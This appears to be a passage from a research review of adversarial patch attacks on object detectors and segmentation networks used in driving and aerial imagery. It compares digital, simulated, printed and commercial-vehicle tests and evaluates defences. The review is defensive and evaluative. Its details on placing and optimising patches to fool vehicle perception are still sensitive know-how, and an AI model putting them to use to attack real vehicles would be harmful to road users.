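*Breaking the Illusion* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of patch attack on detectors: "local" patches, which have to overlap the object they hide, and "global" patches, which attack the image as a whole. A local patch replaces some of the evidence for the object with misleading evidence. Unless a global patch lands on an object, it has to act through the connections in the detector that let one part of the image affect predictions elsewhere.

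Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patch placements on the same YOLOv3 detector, which finds cars from above. One patch lay on the car's roof, another was three strips on the ground around the car, and a third was two strips along its sides. Clean mAP was 56.2%. The table includes control patches with random content, and its last two columns give the average fall in objectness.

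| Placement | mAP, random | mAP, optimised | Objectness lost, random | Objectness lost, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 29% | 73% |
| Around the car | 27.3% | 7.5% | 21% | 86% |
| Both sides | 39.7% | 10.9% | 16% | 67% |

Woo and Lee conclude that strips around the car are the most effective patches in digital tests, but the roof patch is slightly stronger when measured by mAP rather than objectness. Adding simulated weather during optimisation made all three patches weaker by objectness but stronger by mAP.

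The random strips beside the car lowered mAP from 56.2% to 27.3%, 59% of the drop that the optimised strips caused. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, random content in a far corner had no effect. Strips directly against a car probably disturb its outline and shadow, which a detector can use without any long-range context. The success of patches beside an object is therefore weak evidence about patches far from it.

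When Woo and Lee printed the patches, the roof patch worked much better than the strips on the ground. On two cars standing in the sun, the roof patch cut average objectness to 25% and 29% of its normal value, while the strips cut it to 43% and 75%. They suggest that the strips depend on precise alignment with the car, which changes with the viewpoint, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. Two cars and one detector are not much to generalise from, but the explanation is plausible.

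*SwitchPatch* (2025) studies patches that an attacker can switch between effects with a trigger. It reports that, with a separate trigger beside a stop sign, the success rate on YOLOv5 fell from 95.5% to 51.5% as the trigger moved away from the sign, and that the effect was negligible beyond 30 centimetres. The paper attributes this partly to the network's receptive field and partly to limited variation of position during optimisation. A trigger trained for greater distances might therefore work from further away.

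The size of a false object can depend on where the patch is placed. According to *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), a patch that overlapped a real product could produce a false box about the size of the product, while a patch in the background produced boxes limited by the patch's own size. A small poster may therefore hide a distant pedestrian more easily than it can make a detector report a large one that isn't there.

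### Current detectors and driving data

Most recent work places the patch on the object. The study that most directly claims to address automated driving is *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (April 2026), in which Zhu, Zhou and colleagues optimised one patch, called AdvAD, on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. They adjusted the weight of each detector during training so that neither dominated, and pasted the patch at the centre of every detected object. Their numerical tests used COCO and VOC rather than driving scenes.

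On COCO, AdvAD lowered mAP to 23.6% for YOLOv5, 29.3% for Faster R-CNN and 32.1% for SSD. The table has no scores for clean images, so the best comparison is with a plain grey patch in the same position, which gave 58.9%, 47.0% and 56.9%. SSD was the only detector that Zhu and colleagues did not use to train the patch. Its mAP was about 25 points lower with AdvAD than with the grey patch, which is good evidence that the attack transfers, although SSD is only one detector and dates from 2016.

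The cause of that transfer is less clear. Removing the classification part of the objective made the patch slightly more effective against SSD, with an mAP of 30.3%, and so did removing the term that keeps the patch smooth. An older patch did slightly more damage than AdvAD to YOLOv5 on VOC. Zhu and colleagues also describe tests in the CARLA simulator and with printed patches, but they show example images rather than success rates.

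Cao and colleagues tested 11 detectors, including newer ones such as YOLO11 and RT-DETR2, on seven real driving datasets with images at least 1,200 pixels wide. They trained their patches on smaller photographs, then overlaid the patches on every person in the frame. By their strict definition, a patch trained on YOLOv5 hid at least one person in 37% of KITTI images and 64% of images from the larger bdd100k.

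They point out that pedestrians in driving images are often small, and a patch on a pedestrian shrinks along with the person. A patch on a billboard near the camera would not have this problem, so we can't assume that results for patches on people also hold for patches elsewhere.

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) trained YOLOv5s on 70,000 driving images from bdd100k and attacked it with a patch that covered 9.8% of the image during optimisation. The optimisation varied the patch's position and scale and lowered the confidence of all boxes, which makes the attack global. But the patch can land on an object, so the attack does not isolate long-range effects as the corner test did. To make detectors more robust, *PBCAT* (2025) trains them on attacked images with patches at random positions inside object boxes.

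| Study | Detectors | Images | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, SSD | Everyday photographs | On the object |
| Yan and colleagues | Pedestrian detectors | People | On the body |
| Cao and colleagues | 11, including YOLO11 and RT-DETR2 | Everyday and driving | On the person |
| Woo and Lee | YOLOv3 | Aerial | On the car and right beside it |
| *SwitchPatch* | YOLOv5 | Stop signs | Beside the sign |
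| *A Real-Time Defense* | YOLOv5s | Driving | Varied |

Nobody appears to have repeated the far-corner test on a detector from 2025 or 2026, and it is hard to guess whether these detectors would be more or less vulnerable. RT-DETR uses attention, which the SegFormer results suggest may increase a patch's reach, but better training may have made detectors less dependent on any one region. The certificates for detectors described earlier guarantee that some objects will still be detected despite a distant patch, but they don't show how many of the others an actual patch would remove.

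The missing experiment would not take many resources. A researcher could optimise a patch in a fixed corner of bdd100k images for RT-DETR2 and YOLO11, use a grey patch in the same corner as a control, and score only objects at a known distance from the patch. Reporting the share of pedestrians with no overlapping predicted box, at the confidence threshold a car would use, would avoid most of the scoring problems above.

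## Tests in simulation, with printed patches and on commercial vehicles

Nearly all the patches described so far existed only in image files. Printing, daylight, the camera lens and a changing viewpoint all alter how a physical patch looks in the image, and Woo and Lee's tests with printed strips beside cars suggest that much of the effect can be lost as a result. For segmentation, the Pisa laboratory tracked this loss from Cityscapes images to virtual billboards in the CARLA simulator and then to a printed poster. It first published this work as *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022). Rossolini and colleagues then added attacks with two patches and attacks that force a chosen label.

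### One patch and two on Cityscapes

The largest patch measured 300 × 600 pixels, or 8.6% of the frame. In the two-patch tests, the team split almost the same total area between a patch in the left half of the image and one in the right. The table gives mIoU over the pixels outside the patches. The random patches have unoptimised content and serve as controls.

| Network | Clean | One random | One optimised | Two random | Two optimised |
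|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| BiSeNet | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| DDRNet | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

Rossolini and colleagues conclude that two patches generally do more harm than one. But two random patches also do more harm than one, so it is fairer to compare optimised patches with the same number of random ones. By that measure, adding a second patch raises the loss from 32 to 47 points for ICNet and from 23 to 37 for DDRNet, but lowers it from 43 to 40 for BiSeNet. With medium-sized patches, BiSeNet's loss falls from 35 points to 18 when a second patch is added.

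Patch position may explain part of the gain for ICNet and DDRNet. If damage stays near a patch, two patches far apart affect more of the image than one patch in the middle. Testing each of the two patches alone, in its own half of the frame, would show whether their effects are additive.

In at least one network, the damage spreads well beyond the patch. Nesti and colleagues also attacked PSPNet, which is too slow for real-time use. A single universal patch of the largest size lowered its mIoU from 0.67 to 0.01 and its accuracy averaged over classes to 0.06. A network that gave every pixel the same one of 19 labels would score 0.05 on the second measure, so the patch seems to have corrupted nearly the whole prediction.

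Weak optimisation, which makes some attacks on fixed regions hard to interpret, is less of a worry here. The team split the pixels outside the patch into those the network still labelled correctly and those it already mislabelled, scaled the gradients of the two groups to the same length, and then weighted the first group by the share of pixels still correct. In a test on ICNet with a medium-sized patch, this loss converged after about 25 passes through the training images. The ordinary cross-entropy attack was still improving slowly after 200 passes, which took nearly six hours.

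### Which labels a patch could force

Forcing a particular error is harder than lowering mIoU, which requires only errors of some kind, especially since Rossolini and colleagues also required every other label to stay unchanged. They tried to make the network label road as sidewalk, and to make it label sidewalk, pedestrians or cars as the class of the nearest other object. They used two patches because one rarely worked.

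The table shows the attacked class's intersection over union before and after the attack, first for patches fitted to one image and then for universal patches.

| Change | ICNet, one image | ICNet, universal | BiSeNet, one image | BiSeNet, universal | DDRNet, one image | DDRNet, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road to sidewalk | 0.96 → 0.81 | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.96 → 0.07 | 0.98 → 0.37 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.98 → 0.12 |
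| Sidewalk to nearest class | 0.77 → 0.12 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.78 → 0.47 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.84 → 0.08 | 0.90 → 0.52 |
| Pedestrian to nearest class | 0.48 → 0.19 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.26 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Car to nearest class | 0.86 → 0.45 | not reported | 0.86 → 0.44 | not reported | 0.90 → 0.30 | not reported |

A universal pair of patches could make DDRNet miss most of the road but almost none of the pedestrians. Rossolini and colleagues point out that pedestrians vary in position and appearance between images. But road fills the lower part of nearly every frame, so one pattern can work for all of them.

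Patches fitted to a single image removed well over half of the overlap between DDRNet's predicted pedestrians and the true ones. This is a serious weakness in the network, but an attacker who puts up a poster cannot refit it for every frame. All these tests were also digital, and the team did not print a patch that targets a chosen class.

### Two ways to model where the patch will be

Expectation over transformation, the usual way to prepare a universal patch for unknown positions, varies the patch at random during optimisation. On Cityscapes, the team scaled the patch to between 80% and 120% of its size, added noise, and kept its centre within half a patch width and half a patch height of the middle of the image. They kept the shifts small because larger ones made the optimisation less stable.

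For the largest patch, this means shifts of up to 300 pixels sideways and 150 up or down. At its normal size, the patch therefore always touches the middle of the frame, where a driver sees the road ahead. It also always faces the camera squarely, whereas a poster on a roadside wall would appear off to one side and at an angle.

The second method calculates where the patch will appear. CARLA provides the exact position and orientation of both the camera and the billboard. Let p be a point on the billboard, T₁ the transformation from the billboard's coordinates to the world's, and T₂ the transformation from the world's coordinates to the camera's. The camera matrix K then projects the point into the image:

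pixel = K · T₂ · T₁ · p,

after division by the point's depth. Projecting the four corners gives the quadrilateral into which the optimiser warps the patch. Each training image has its own quadrilateral, so the patch shrinks and slants as it would from the road.

Under this projection, a surface that faces the camera and is W metres wide at a distance of d metres appears f · W / d pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) give CARLA's default field of view as 90 degrees in their supplementary material, so f is 1,024 for an image 2,048 pixels wide.

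### Virtual billboards

The CARLA tests used three places in one virtual town, in one kind of weather. The team optimised each patch on 150 images, placed it on a virtual billboard measuring 3.75 × 7.5 metres, and rendered 100 new images from a car's viewpoint. Unlike patches pasted into an image file, these had to work under the simulator's lighting and surface rendering.

The table compares the average drop in mIoU in CARLA with the drop on Cityscapes. All figures are in points below the mIoU with the matching random patch, so they exclude the damage from simply having something on the billboard.

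| Test | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, one patch of 300 × 600 pixels | 32 | 43 | 23 |
| Cityscapes, one patch of 150 × 300 pixels | 14 | 19 | 7 |
| CARLA, one billboard, random shifts | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| CARLA, one billboard, projected | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| CARLA, two billboards, random shifts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CARLA, two billboards, projected | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Even the small Cityscapes patch does several times as much damage to ICNet and BiSeNet as a billboard does. DDRNet loses about as much to a billboard as to the small patch, so patch size may account for most of the difference between Cityscapes patches and billboards for that network.

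Projection matters little with one billboard but considerably more with two. Rossolini and colleagues report that projection beat random shifts in every setting, but several results are ties and random shifts did slightly better in one setting. They also write that using two billboards greatly improved the attack. The second billboard doubled the area, but the average loss from projected patches, relative to random patches, rose only from 5.7 to 7.2 points.

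The effect varied widely between scenes, which the averages don't show. One projected billboard lowered BiSeNet's score by 13 points in the first scene and by 2 in each of the other two. DDRNet's score fell by 13 points in the second scene and by 5 or 6 in the others. Three scenes are too few to tell which features of a street explain the variation.

Nesti and colleagues also tested billboards carrying patches that had been optimised at one fixed position, without shifts or noise. On Cityscapes, these patches were by far the strongest. The largest lowered DDRNet's mIoU to 0.09, compared with 0.45 for the patch trained with random shifts. In CARLA, every network's scores with these patches were within two points of its scores with random patches in every scene. The attack that does the most damage in an image file can therefore fail on a surface, and ranking attacks by digital damage may be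 close to useless for judging posters.

### The poster

For the physical trial, the team drove through their city with an action camera on the dashboard and collected 1,000 images. The images had no labels, so the optimiser used ICNet's own predictions as the correct answers. It placed the patch by random shifts because the team lacked the site measurements that the projection method needs. They printed the optimised patch as a 1 × 2 metre poster, along with a random patch for comparison, and filmed near their laboratory.

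The optimised poster changed the labels in a sizeable area around itself, while the random one did not. Labels far from the poster stayed the same. The affected area grew as the camera approached.

Rossolini and colleagues covered the poster with white pixels in each frame, ran ICNet again, and counted how many labels outside the poster changed. In the earlier frames, fewer than 15% did. This measures the difference between a poster and a white rectangle, which may itself affect the network. Also, 15% may not be a small share if the changed labels include the road.

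Based on the same trial, the team questioned the practical relevance of such attacks in the conference paper but described them as a possible threat in its supplement, noting that legal billboards can be much larger than the poster. The virtual billboards had 14 times the poster's area.

Nesti and colleagues tested the printed patch on one network at one site. They did not test it on PSPNet, whose accuracy had collapsed under a digital patch, or on BiSeNet or DDRNet. They mention practical obstacles, such as finding a quiet street corner where the network performs well, the cost of printing on a large rigid surface, and weather that changes during the day. These are good reasons for a small trial, but the result is closer to a demonstration than to a measurement of how far a printed patch's effect extends across an image.

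### Size, placement and scoring

Apparent size probably explains much of the gap between the poster and the digital patches. With the simulator's camera, a 2-metre poster appears 600 pixels wide at a distance of 3.4 metres. If its outer edge is 5 metres to the side of the camera's path, part of it is out of view at that distance. The whole poster is in view only from 5 metres or more, where it is at most 410 pixels wide. At 20 metres, it is 102 pixels wide and covers about 0.25% of the image.

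(The dashboard camera had a different lens, so the exact distances in the trial would differ.)

The CARLA patches had 300 pixels across 7.5 metres, so one patch pixel covered one image pixel at about 26 metres. From further away, the camera averages neighbouring patch pixels, and fine detail is lost. According to the supplement, attacks were weaker when the patch had too many or too few pixels.

The comparison also depends on whether the score counts the patch's own area. Rossolini and colleagues excluded it on Cityscapes but included it in CARLA, where the billboard was part of the rendered scene. The earlier conference paper reports lower Cityscapes scores for patches of the same size, apparently because it counted the whole image. For ICNet, the largest random patch scores 0.60 in the conference paper and 0.75 in the later one, while the optimised patch scores 0.38 and 0.43 respectively.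 Counting the patch's area thus lowers both scores but also shrinks the gap between random and optimised patches from 32 to 22 points.

An attacker may also not know which network a car uses. In tests reported in the supplement, universal patches of 200 × 400 pixels lowered mIoU by 12 to 50 points more than a random patch did on the network they were optimised for, but by only 2 to 9 points more on other networks. Printed patches would presumably transfer even less well, though the team did not test this.

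### Printed decals seen from above

Printing itself may weaken a patch, since no printer can reproduce every colour on a screen. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied decals on vehicle roofs, photographed almost straight down from a drone. They printed a chart of 216 colours on one printer, scanned it, and found that the colours' average chroma, or colourfulness, had fallen by 46%.

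They then optimised two kinds of decal that differed only in the available colours, and tested both in rendered aerial images. Using printable colours strengthened the attack on three of six ordinary segmentation networks and made no clear difference on the other three. It weakened the attack on a segmenter that takes its classes from text and on two of four object detectors. Further tests ruled out the obvious explanations, such as fewer or duller colours helping the optimiser, and Shrestha and colleagues leave the cause open.

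The Pisa results also suggest that colour range is not the main reason printed patches underperform. Nesti and colleagues found their penalty for unprintable colours unnecessary and set its weight to zero, but considered the penalty for rough, noisy patterns crucial. Light on the patch's surface is harder to rule out as a cause, because the brightness and colours of the Cityscapes patches did not match the scenes around them.

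Decals lost more of their effect when they had to work on more than one image. Shrestha and colleagues used 24 rendered images to compare decals fitted to each image with decals that had to work on every vehicle. They counted the vehicle pixels outside the decal that SegFormer-B0 no longer classified as vehicle.

| Decal | Free colours and detail | Printable design |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to one image | 47.0% | 26.2% |
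| One decal for all vehicles | 6.5% | 3.0% |

Making the decal printable roughly halves its effect beyond its own edges, and making it universal cuts the effect by a factor of seven to nine. The decals fitted to a single image did not have to withstand simulated printing or changes of view, so their effect is an upper limit, not what a realistic attack would achieve.

Universality is therefore also the likely reason SegFormer collapsed in the benchmark but lost little to Aggarwal and colleagues' patch. However, "outside the decal" means the rest of the same vehicle, a matter of tens of pixels, so the table shows little about effects across a whole street.

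Rankings from tests with patches fitted to one image may not carry over to universal patches. SegFormer-B0 missed only 12.7% of the vehicles it had previously found when tested with the printable decal, even though the decal was optimised on that network. The same decal made DeepLabv3, a convolutional network, miss 76.8%, compared with 17.3% for an unoptimised decal of the same size.

That control matters most for detectors. YOLOv8n missed 6.3% of vehicles with the decal that used free colours and 3.7% with an unoptimised one, so more than half of the apparent success came from having any object on the roof. The two decals' miss rates differed by no more than 2.6 percentage points for any detector.

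### What zero successes can prove

Shrestha and colleagues also printed small decals, stuck them on die-cast model vehicles, and photographed each vehicle with and without its decal. The models are a reasonable substitute for size, because an object one-fiftieth as long, photographed from one-fiftieth of the distance, takes up the same number of pixels. But toy paint under indoor light may look different from a real roof outdoors.

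None of the printed decals fooled the network. If all n trials fail, the highest success rate that remains plausible at a confidence level of 1 − α is

p_max = 1 − α^(1/n).

Shrestha and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.133 on the success rate of the printed decals. At the usual 95% confidence, this corresponds to 21 trials without a success. The simulated success rate was 0.121, just below the bound, so the experiment does not rule out that the decals work as well in print as in simulation.

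If the true rate were 0.121, 21 independent trials would all fail about 7% of the time. Three more failures would have pushed the bound below the simulated rate, and testing three more photographs would have taken little extra work. However, the formula assumes independent trials, and photographs of the same model are not fully independent. The trial is slight evidence that printing weakened the attack.

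### The same patch from different places

The Pisa poster worked better from nearby, but a test on one approach to one wall cannot show how success depends on distance, angle and surroundings. Yuan and Zhang (2026) map this in *AdvScene*. They photograph a real place from many positions, reconstruct it as a three-dimensional model, and attach a fixed patch to a surface in the model. They then render the scene from thousands of viewpoints. The viewpoints where the attack succeeds form what they call the patch's operational envelope.

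To check the renderings, they printed patches meant to make an image classifier output a chosen wrong label. They fixed the patches to seven objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and photographed each object about 305 times. The table shows how often the patches succeeded in the photographs, with the rate in the matching renderings in brackets.

| Distance | Less than 15° off centre | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
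|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 63% (59%) | 30% (32%) | 0.2% (0%) |
| 1 to 3 m | 61% (64%) | 49% (53%) | 67% (62%) |
| Over 3 m | 25% (42%) | 20% (35%) | no data |

Most digital tests warp a flat patch and paste it into the image. For close views from a sharp angle, this method predicted a 60% success rate. The real rate was almost zero, so tests that don't model the geometry can falsely indicate a danger.

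Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between renderings and photographs, but they compare only the overall success rates, 46.0% and 45.3%, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, the renderings overstate success by 15 to 17 percentage points. Those are the distances that matter for a car, which covers 3 metres in about a fifth of a second at 50 km/h.

Yuan and Zhang also rendered patches on traffic signs in 28 driving scenes from the Waymo dataset, with YOLOv8 and RT-DETR as the detectors. Moving the camera in one direction from the view used for optimisation often weakened a patch more than moving it in the other, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. The two detectors were also vulnerable from different viewpoints. These results make the large differences between the three CARLA scenes less surprising.

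In a separate test on everyday objects, patches optimised without random transformations almost never worked beyond the original view. Varying the geometry during optimisation helped far more than varying blur or image quality, and penalties for unprintable colours made little difference. This agrees with Nesti and colleagues' billboard results.

Every *AdvScene* patch sits on the object it attacks, and none targets a segmentation network. The same reconstruction could be used to test spatial robustness by attaching the patch to a wall and scoring the labels predicted for the road.

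### Vehicles on sale

A test on a production car is more realistic than any of these, but reveals less about the network. The car might show its driver a speed limit or a stop sign, but it doesn't output a label for every pixel, so nobody outside the company can measure accuracy away from the patch.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ningfei Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks against the sign recognition systems in commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system. Most did not carry over to other systems, and overall success was much lower than academic results had suggested.

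One likely reason is that many commercial systems, once they have recognised a sign, keep the result until the car passes the place where the sign applies. A patch that hides a sign therefore has to work during the whole approach, whereas a false sign needs to be recognised only briefly.

A patch's success rate per frame can overstate or understate its effect over a whole approach to a sign. Suppose a patch hides a sign in 90% of frames, and the camera records 20 frames during the approach. If the frames were independent, the sign would stay hidden for the whole approach only 12% of the time. Under the same assumption, a false sign that the system detects in only 10% of frames would enter its memory 88% of the time. The true figures would be less extreme, because consecutive frames are similar and systems may require several detections before they accept a sign.

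These attacks targeted signs, so they didn't test whether a poster could change what a commercial car perceives elsewhere in the scene. They show that results from a network tested alone can be a poor predictor of how the product built around it behaves.

### From a wrong label to a wrong manoeuvre

The Pisa tests scored single frames, and no vehicle steered or braked based on the attacked predictions. Whether an error matters depends on where it is and how long it lasts. The car's path need not change if a poster makes the network mistake the building behind it for vegetation. But if a patch erases the edge of the sidewalk from the prediction, as happened to ICNet near a virtual billboard, the car could misjudge where it may drive.

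The poster's effect was strongest at close range, so a moving car would be strongly affected only briefly. At 50 km/h, a car takes 0.36 seconds to go from 10 metres to 5 metres from the poster. A system that combines several frames might ignore such a short error. The camera of a car waiting at a traffic light beside the poster would capture it for much longer, but a wrong label is less dangerous when the car is standing still.

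A lidar or radar may still detect a pedestrian whom the segmentation network misses. But these sensors would probably not help much when the network labels road as sidewalk, because the two differ mainly in appearance and a few centimetres of height. Yuan and Zhang state that they did not test complete driving systems with such sensors.

A small drop in mIoU does not prove that the car is safe, because the score does not show where the errors are. CARLA could help settle whether it is, since it simulates driving as well as images. Researchers could have a planner steer by the predicted labels, drive the same route once past a random billboard and once past an optimised one, and compare braking, lane position and collisions.

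## Changes to the network or its monitoring, and what they achieve

Engineers can address these errors by changing the network so that a patch has less influence on distant pixels, or by adding a monitor that raises an alert when a prediction looks unsafe. A change to the network can restore correct labels, and if limiting the patch's influence restores accuracy, that influence was part of the failure. An alert does not correct the labels, but a car could respond by slowing down or relying on other sensors. Both defences may look better than they are unless engineers test them against an attacker who knows about them, and at patch positions they did not use for tuning.

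### Limiting the attention a patch can attract

Yuan and colleagues provide more direct evidence about attention than the benchmark, which compared SegFormer with convolutional networks. They used the "Permute" attack, scored by how closely the output matches the attacker's false labels. PoolFormer, which has the layout of a transformer but uses pooling instead of attention, scored only 9.6%, while Nonlocal, which adds global attention to a convolutional ResNet-50, scored 40.4%. The networks differ in other ways too, but these results suggest that attention contributes more to vulnerability to this attack than the rest of the transformer design does.

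Yuan and colleagues' defence changes how the network computes attention. Normally, the network calculates a raw score a for each pair of positions and applies the softmax function, which divides exp(a) by the sum of the exponentials for all positions. Raw scores have no upper limit, so a patch that produces a very high score can take nearly all the weight. They add two steps to this calculation.

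1. Before the softmax, Max Attention Suppression squeezes each raw score into a fixed range:

   a′ = ½ · (a / (1 + |a|) + 1) · log((N − 1) · T / (1 − T)),

   where N is the number of positions and T is a chosen limit.
2. After the softmax, Random Attention Dropout sets each weight to zero with probability p, during normal operation as well as in training.

The fraction a / (1 + |a|) lies between −1 and 1, so a′ lies between 0 and the logarithm. A weight has its maximum value, T, when its own score is at the top of this range and all the others are at the bottom. The team chose T = 0.3 and p = 0.5.

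This limit applies to each position, but a patch covers many positions. Suppose a transformer divides a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels, and all clean tiles have a raw score of 0. A single tile with an extremely high score gets almost all the weight in ordinary attention, but only about 2% with T = 0.3. A 150 × 150 patch can completely cover 81 tiles, which together can still get about 64%. The defence should therefore work less well against larger patches.

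SegFormer arranges its attention differently, but its results show the same trend.

| Side of patch, pixels | Permute score, no defence | Permute score, with defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.7% | 13.7% | 57% |
| 125 | 41.0% | 24.3% | 41% |
| 150 | 49.3% | 33.7% | 32% |
| 175 | 55.6% | 42.7% | 23% |

Lowering T would reduce the patch's share further but also make attention less selective. At T = 1/N, every position in the image gets the same weight. Yuan and colleagues found that lowering T improved robustness at first and then made it worse.

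Dropout contributes little. On its own, it reduced SegFormer's Permute score from 49.3% to 46.8%, while suppression alone reduced it to 34.1% and the two together to 33.7%. This makes sense for a large patch, because dropout removes about half the weight of both the patch and the clean positions, so the patch's share hardly changes. The chance of dropping all 81 tiles at once is negligible.

### How much accuracy the defence restores

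The table shows results on ADE20K before and after adding both steps. The patches measured 150 × 150 pixels, could take any colours, and were fitted to each image. Pixel accuracy is measured against the true labels outside the patch.

| Network | Attention | Clean mIoU | Permute score | Pixel accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal, ResNet-50 | Global | 42.1% → 42.0% | 40.4% → 14.6% | 9.1% → 25.6% |
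| SegFormer | Global | 48.3% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 33.7% | 7.6% → 13.9% |
| Segmenter, ViT | Global | 49.7% → 49.1% | 70.4% → 53.8% | not reported |
| UPerNet, DeiT | Global | 45.4% → 44.7% | 79.2% → 51.7% | not reported |
| SeMask, Swin | Local | 49.4% → 48.6% | 30.6% → 18.3% | 34.5% → 45.1% |
| UPerNet, Swin | Local | 47.6% → 46.8% | 22.8% → 14.3% | 41.6% → 49.5% |

The defence lowers clean mIoU by less than one point and substantially lowers the attacker's score for every network. But a pixel that doesn't get the attacker's chosen label can still get another wrong one. SegFormer labels 82% of pixels correctly on clean images and only 14% under attack, even with the defence. In the four networks with pixel accuracy figures, the defence restores 9% to 23% of the accuracy that the patch removed.

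Local attention, which compares positions only within small windows, made a bigger difference. Without any defence, UPerNet with a Swin backbone kept 41.6% accuracy under attack, three times as much as the defended SegFormer.

Excessive attention to the patch therefore contributed to the failure, but it is hard to tell how much, since a patch of this size can still attract most of the attention.

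Yuan and colleagues also compared their method with DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training for segmentation, in which the network is trained to label attacked images correctly. The table shows mIoU on Cityscapes with a 100 × 100 patch in the bottom-right corner, optimised to cause errors of any kind.

| Network | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attention defence | DDC-AT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
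| Nonlocal, ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 25.5% | 35.6% | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| SegFormer | 78.6% | 23.6% | 32.7% | 32.9% | 33.5% |
| SeMask, Swin | 79.1% | 37.8% | 51.0% | 49.7% | 52.4% |
| UPerNet, Swin | 78.9% | 35.6% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 51.0% |

The two defences restore similar amounts, and using both gains at most about three points over the better one, so they may largely fix the same part of the problem. DDC-AT takes about three times as long to train and lowers clean mIoU by 0.9 to 2.6 points, compared with 0.2 to 1.1 for the attention defence.

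### Attacks designed for the attention defence

An attacker who knows about the defence could optimise the patch to attract attention as well as cause errors. Yuan and colleagues tested two such attacks, one that rewards high attention to the patch and another that rewards uneven attention in general.

Against the defended SegFormer, these attacks reached Permute scores of 31.2% and 30.8%, while the ordinary attack they were based on reached 33.7%. A well-informed attacker could set the extra term's weight to zero and do at least as well as the ordinary attack, so these results are little evidence of what such an attacker could achieve.

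A stronger test used a version of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which reached 58.4% without the defence and 39.1% with it. The squeezing function flattens at high scores, and its slope at a raw score of 9 is a hundredth of its slope at 0. An attack that follows gradients might therefore fail even if a damaging patch exists, a concern that also applies to the gradient penalty Saha and colleagues used in detectors. One of AutoAttack's four components searches at random instead of following gradients, which makes it less likely that the whole improvement comes from attacks failing in this way. Reporting that component's results separately, with a large number of steps, would give clearer evidence.

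The defence also works when the patch is moved. The team tuned T and p with the patch in its default corner, but the defence lowered the Permute score by 12 to 16 points at every position they tested, including the centre and random positions.

### Training on patches in harmful positions

*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* proposes a defence that leaves the network's design unchanged. For each training image, an attack optimises both the content and the location of a patch to cause any wrong answer, and the network then learns to classify the attacked image correctly. Each patch is fitted to a single image, but the paper cites earlier evidence that training on such patches also helps against universal patches.

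Optimising the patch's location makes better use of training time than placing it at random. If patches are harmful at only 2% of positions, random placement hits a harmful position in about one training image in 50, while a successful search would find one in every image. But the search can fail, and the harmful positions it misses might remain vulnerable after training.

This method is designed for image classifiers, and none of the segmentation studies described so far reports training on patches at optimised locations. For future work, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues suggest the simpler step of altering parts of the training images with established methods such as Cutout and CutMix, which they note researchers rarely use for segmentation.

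Location-optimised training would need some changes to work for segmentation. The training loss should leave out the pixels under the patch, because otherwise the search may find places where the patch just hides something important. A single patch also fools only some of the pixels that patches at its position could fool, so training might need several patches per position, which would take much more computation.

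Even if this training worked, it would reveal less about the cause than limiting attention does, because the network might learn either to rely less on distant regions or to recognise and ignore the texture of the training patches. One could distinguish these explanations by measuring how much a harmless change in one region affects distant class scores before and after training.

### Combining a convolutional network with SegFormer

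In the benchmark, SegFormer did best under noise and some convolutional networks did best under attack. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tried to get both advantages by averaging the class probabilities of two networks:

g = γ · f₁ + (1 − γ) · f₂,

where f₁ is a convolutional network, f₂ is a SegFormer and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. They tested eight pairs, combining each of the two SegFormers with two versions of DeepLabV3, BiSeNet with a ResNet-101 backbone, and DDRNet-23.

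The attacks targeted the combined output directly, with new perturbations optimised for each value of γ. Attacking only one of the networks would have made the combination look too safe. The evaluation used five successive attacks with a limit of 16/255 and scored the pixels outside the attacked region. For noise, it scored the pixels inside the corrupted blocks.

They report that at some weights, such as γ = 0.4, the combination kept most of the convolutional network's robustness to attack and substantially reduced the error under noise. The benefit was clearest with DeepLabV3. Clean accuracy did not fall, and a well-chosen γ could raise it slightly.

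By the equation, γ = 0.4 gives the convolutional network 40% of the weight and SegFormer 60%. But the team writes that raising γ makes the combination more robust to noise and more vulnerable to attack, the reverse of what the equation implies. If γ was SegFormer's weight, the convolutional network had 60% and SegFormer 40%.

The equation's version, with 60% of the weight on SegFormer, is harder to believe because SegFormer was the easier of the two networks to fool. With that weight, SegFormer alone determines the label whenever it gives a class more than 83% probability, because that class then has over half of the combined total. An attacker would only have to make SegFormer confidently wrong. If the convolutional network had 60% of the weight instead, its confident labels would stand whatever SegFormer predicted. The published code should show which version the team ran. Under either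 version, the balance reported as good is a fairly even mix.

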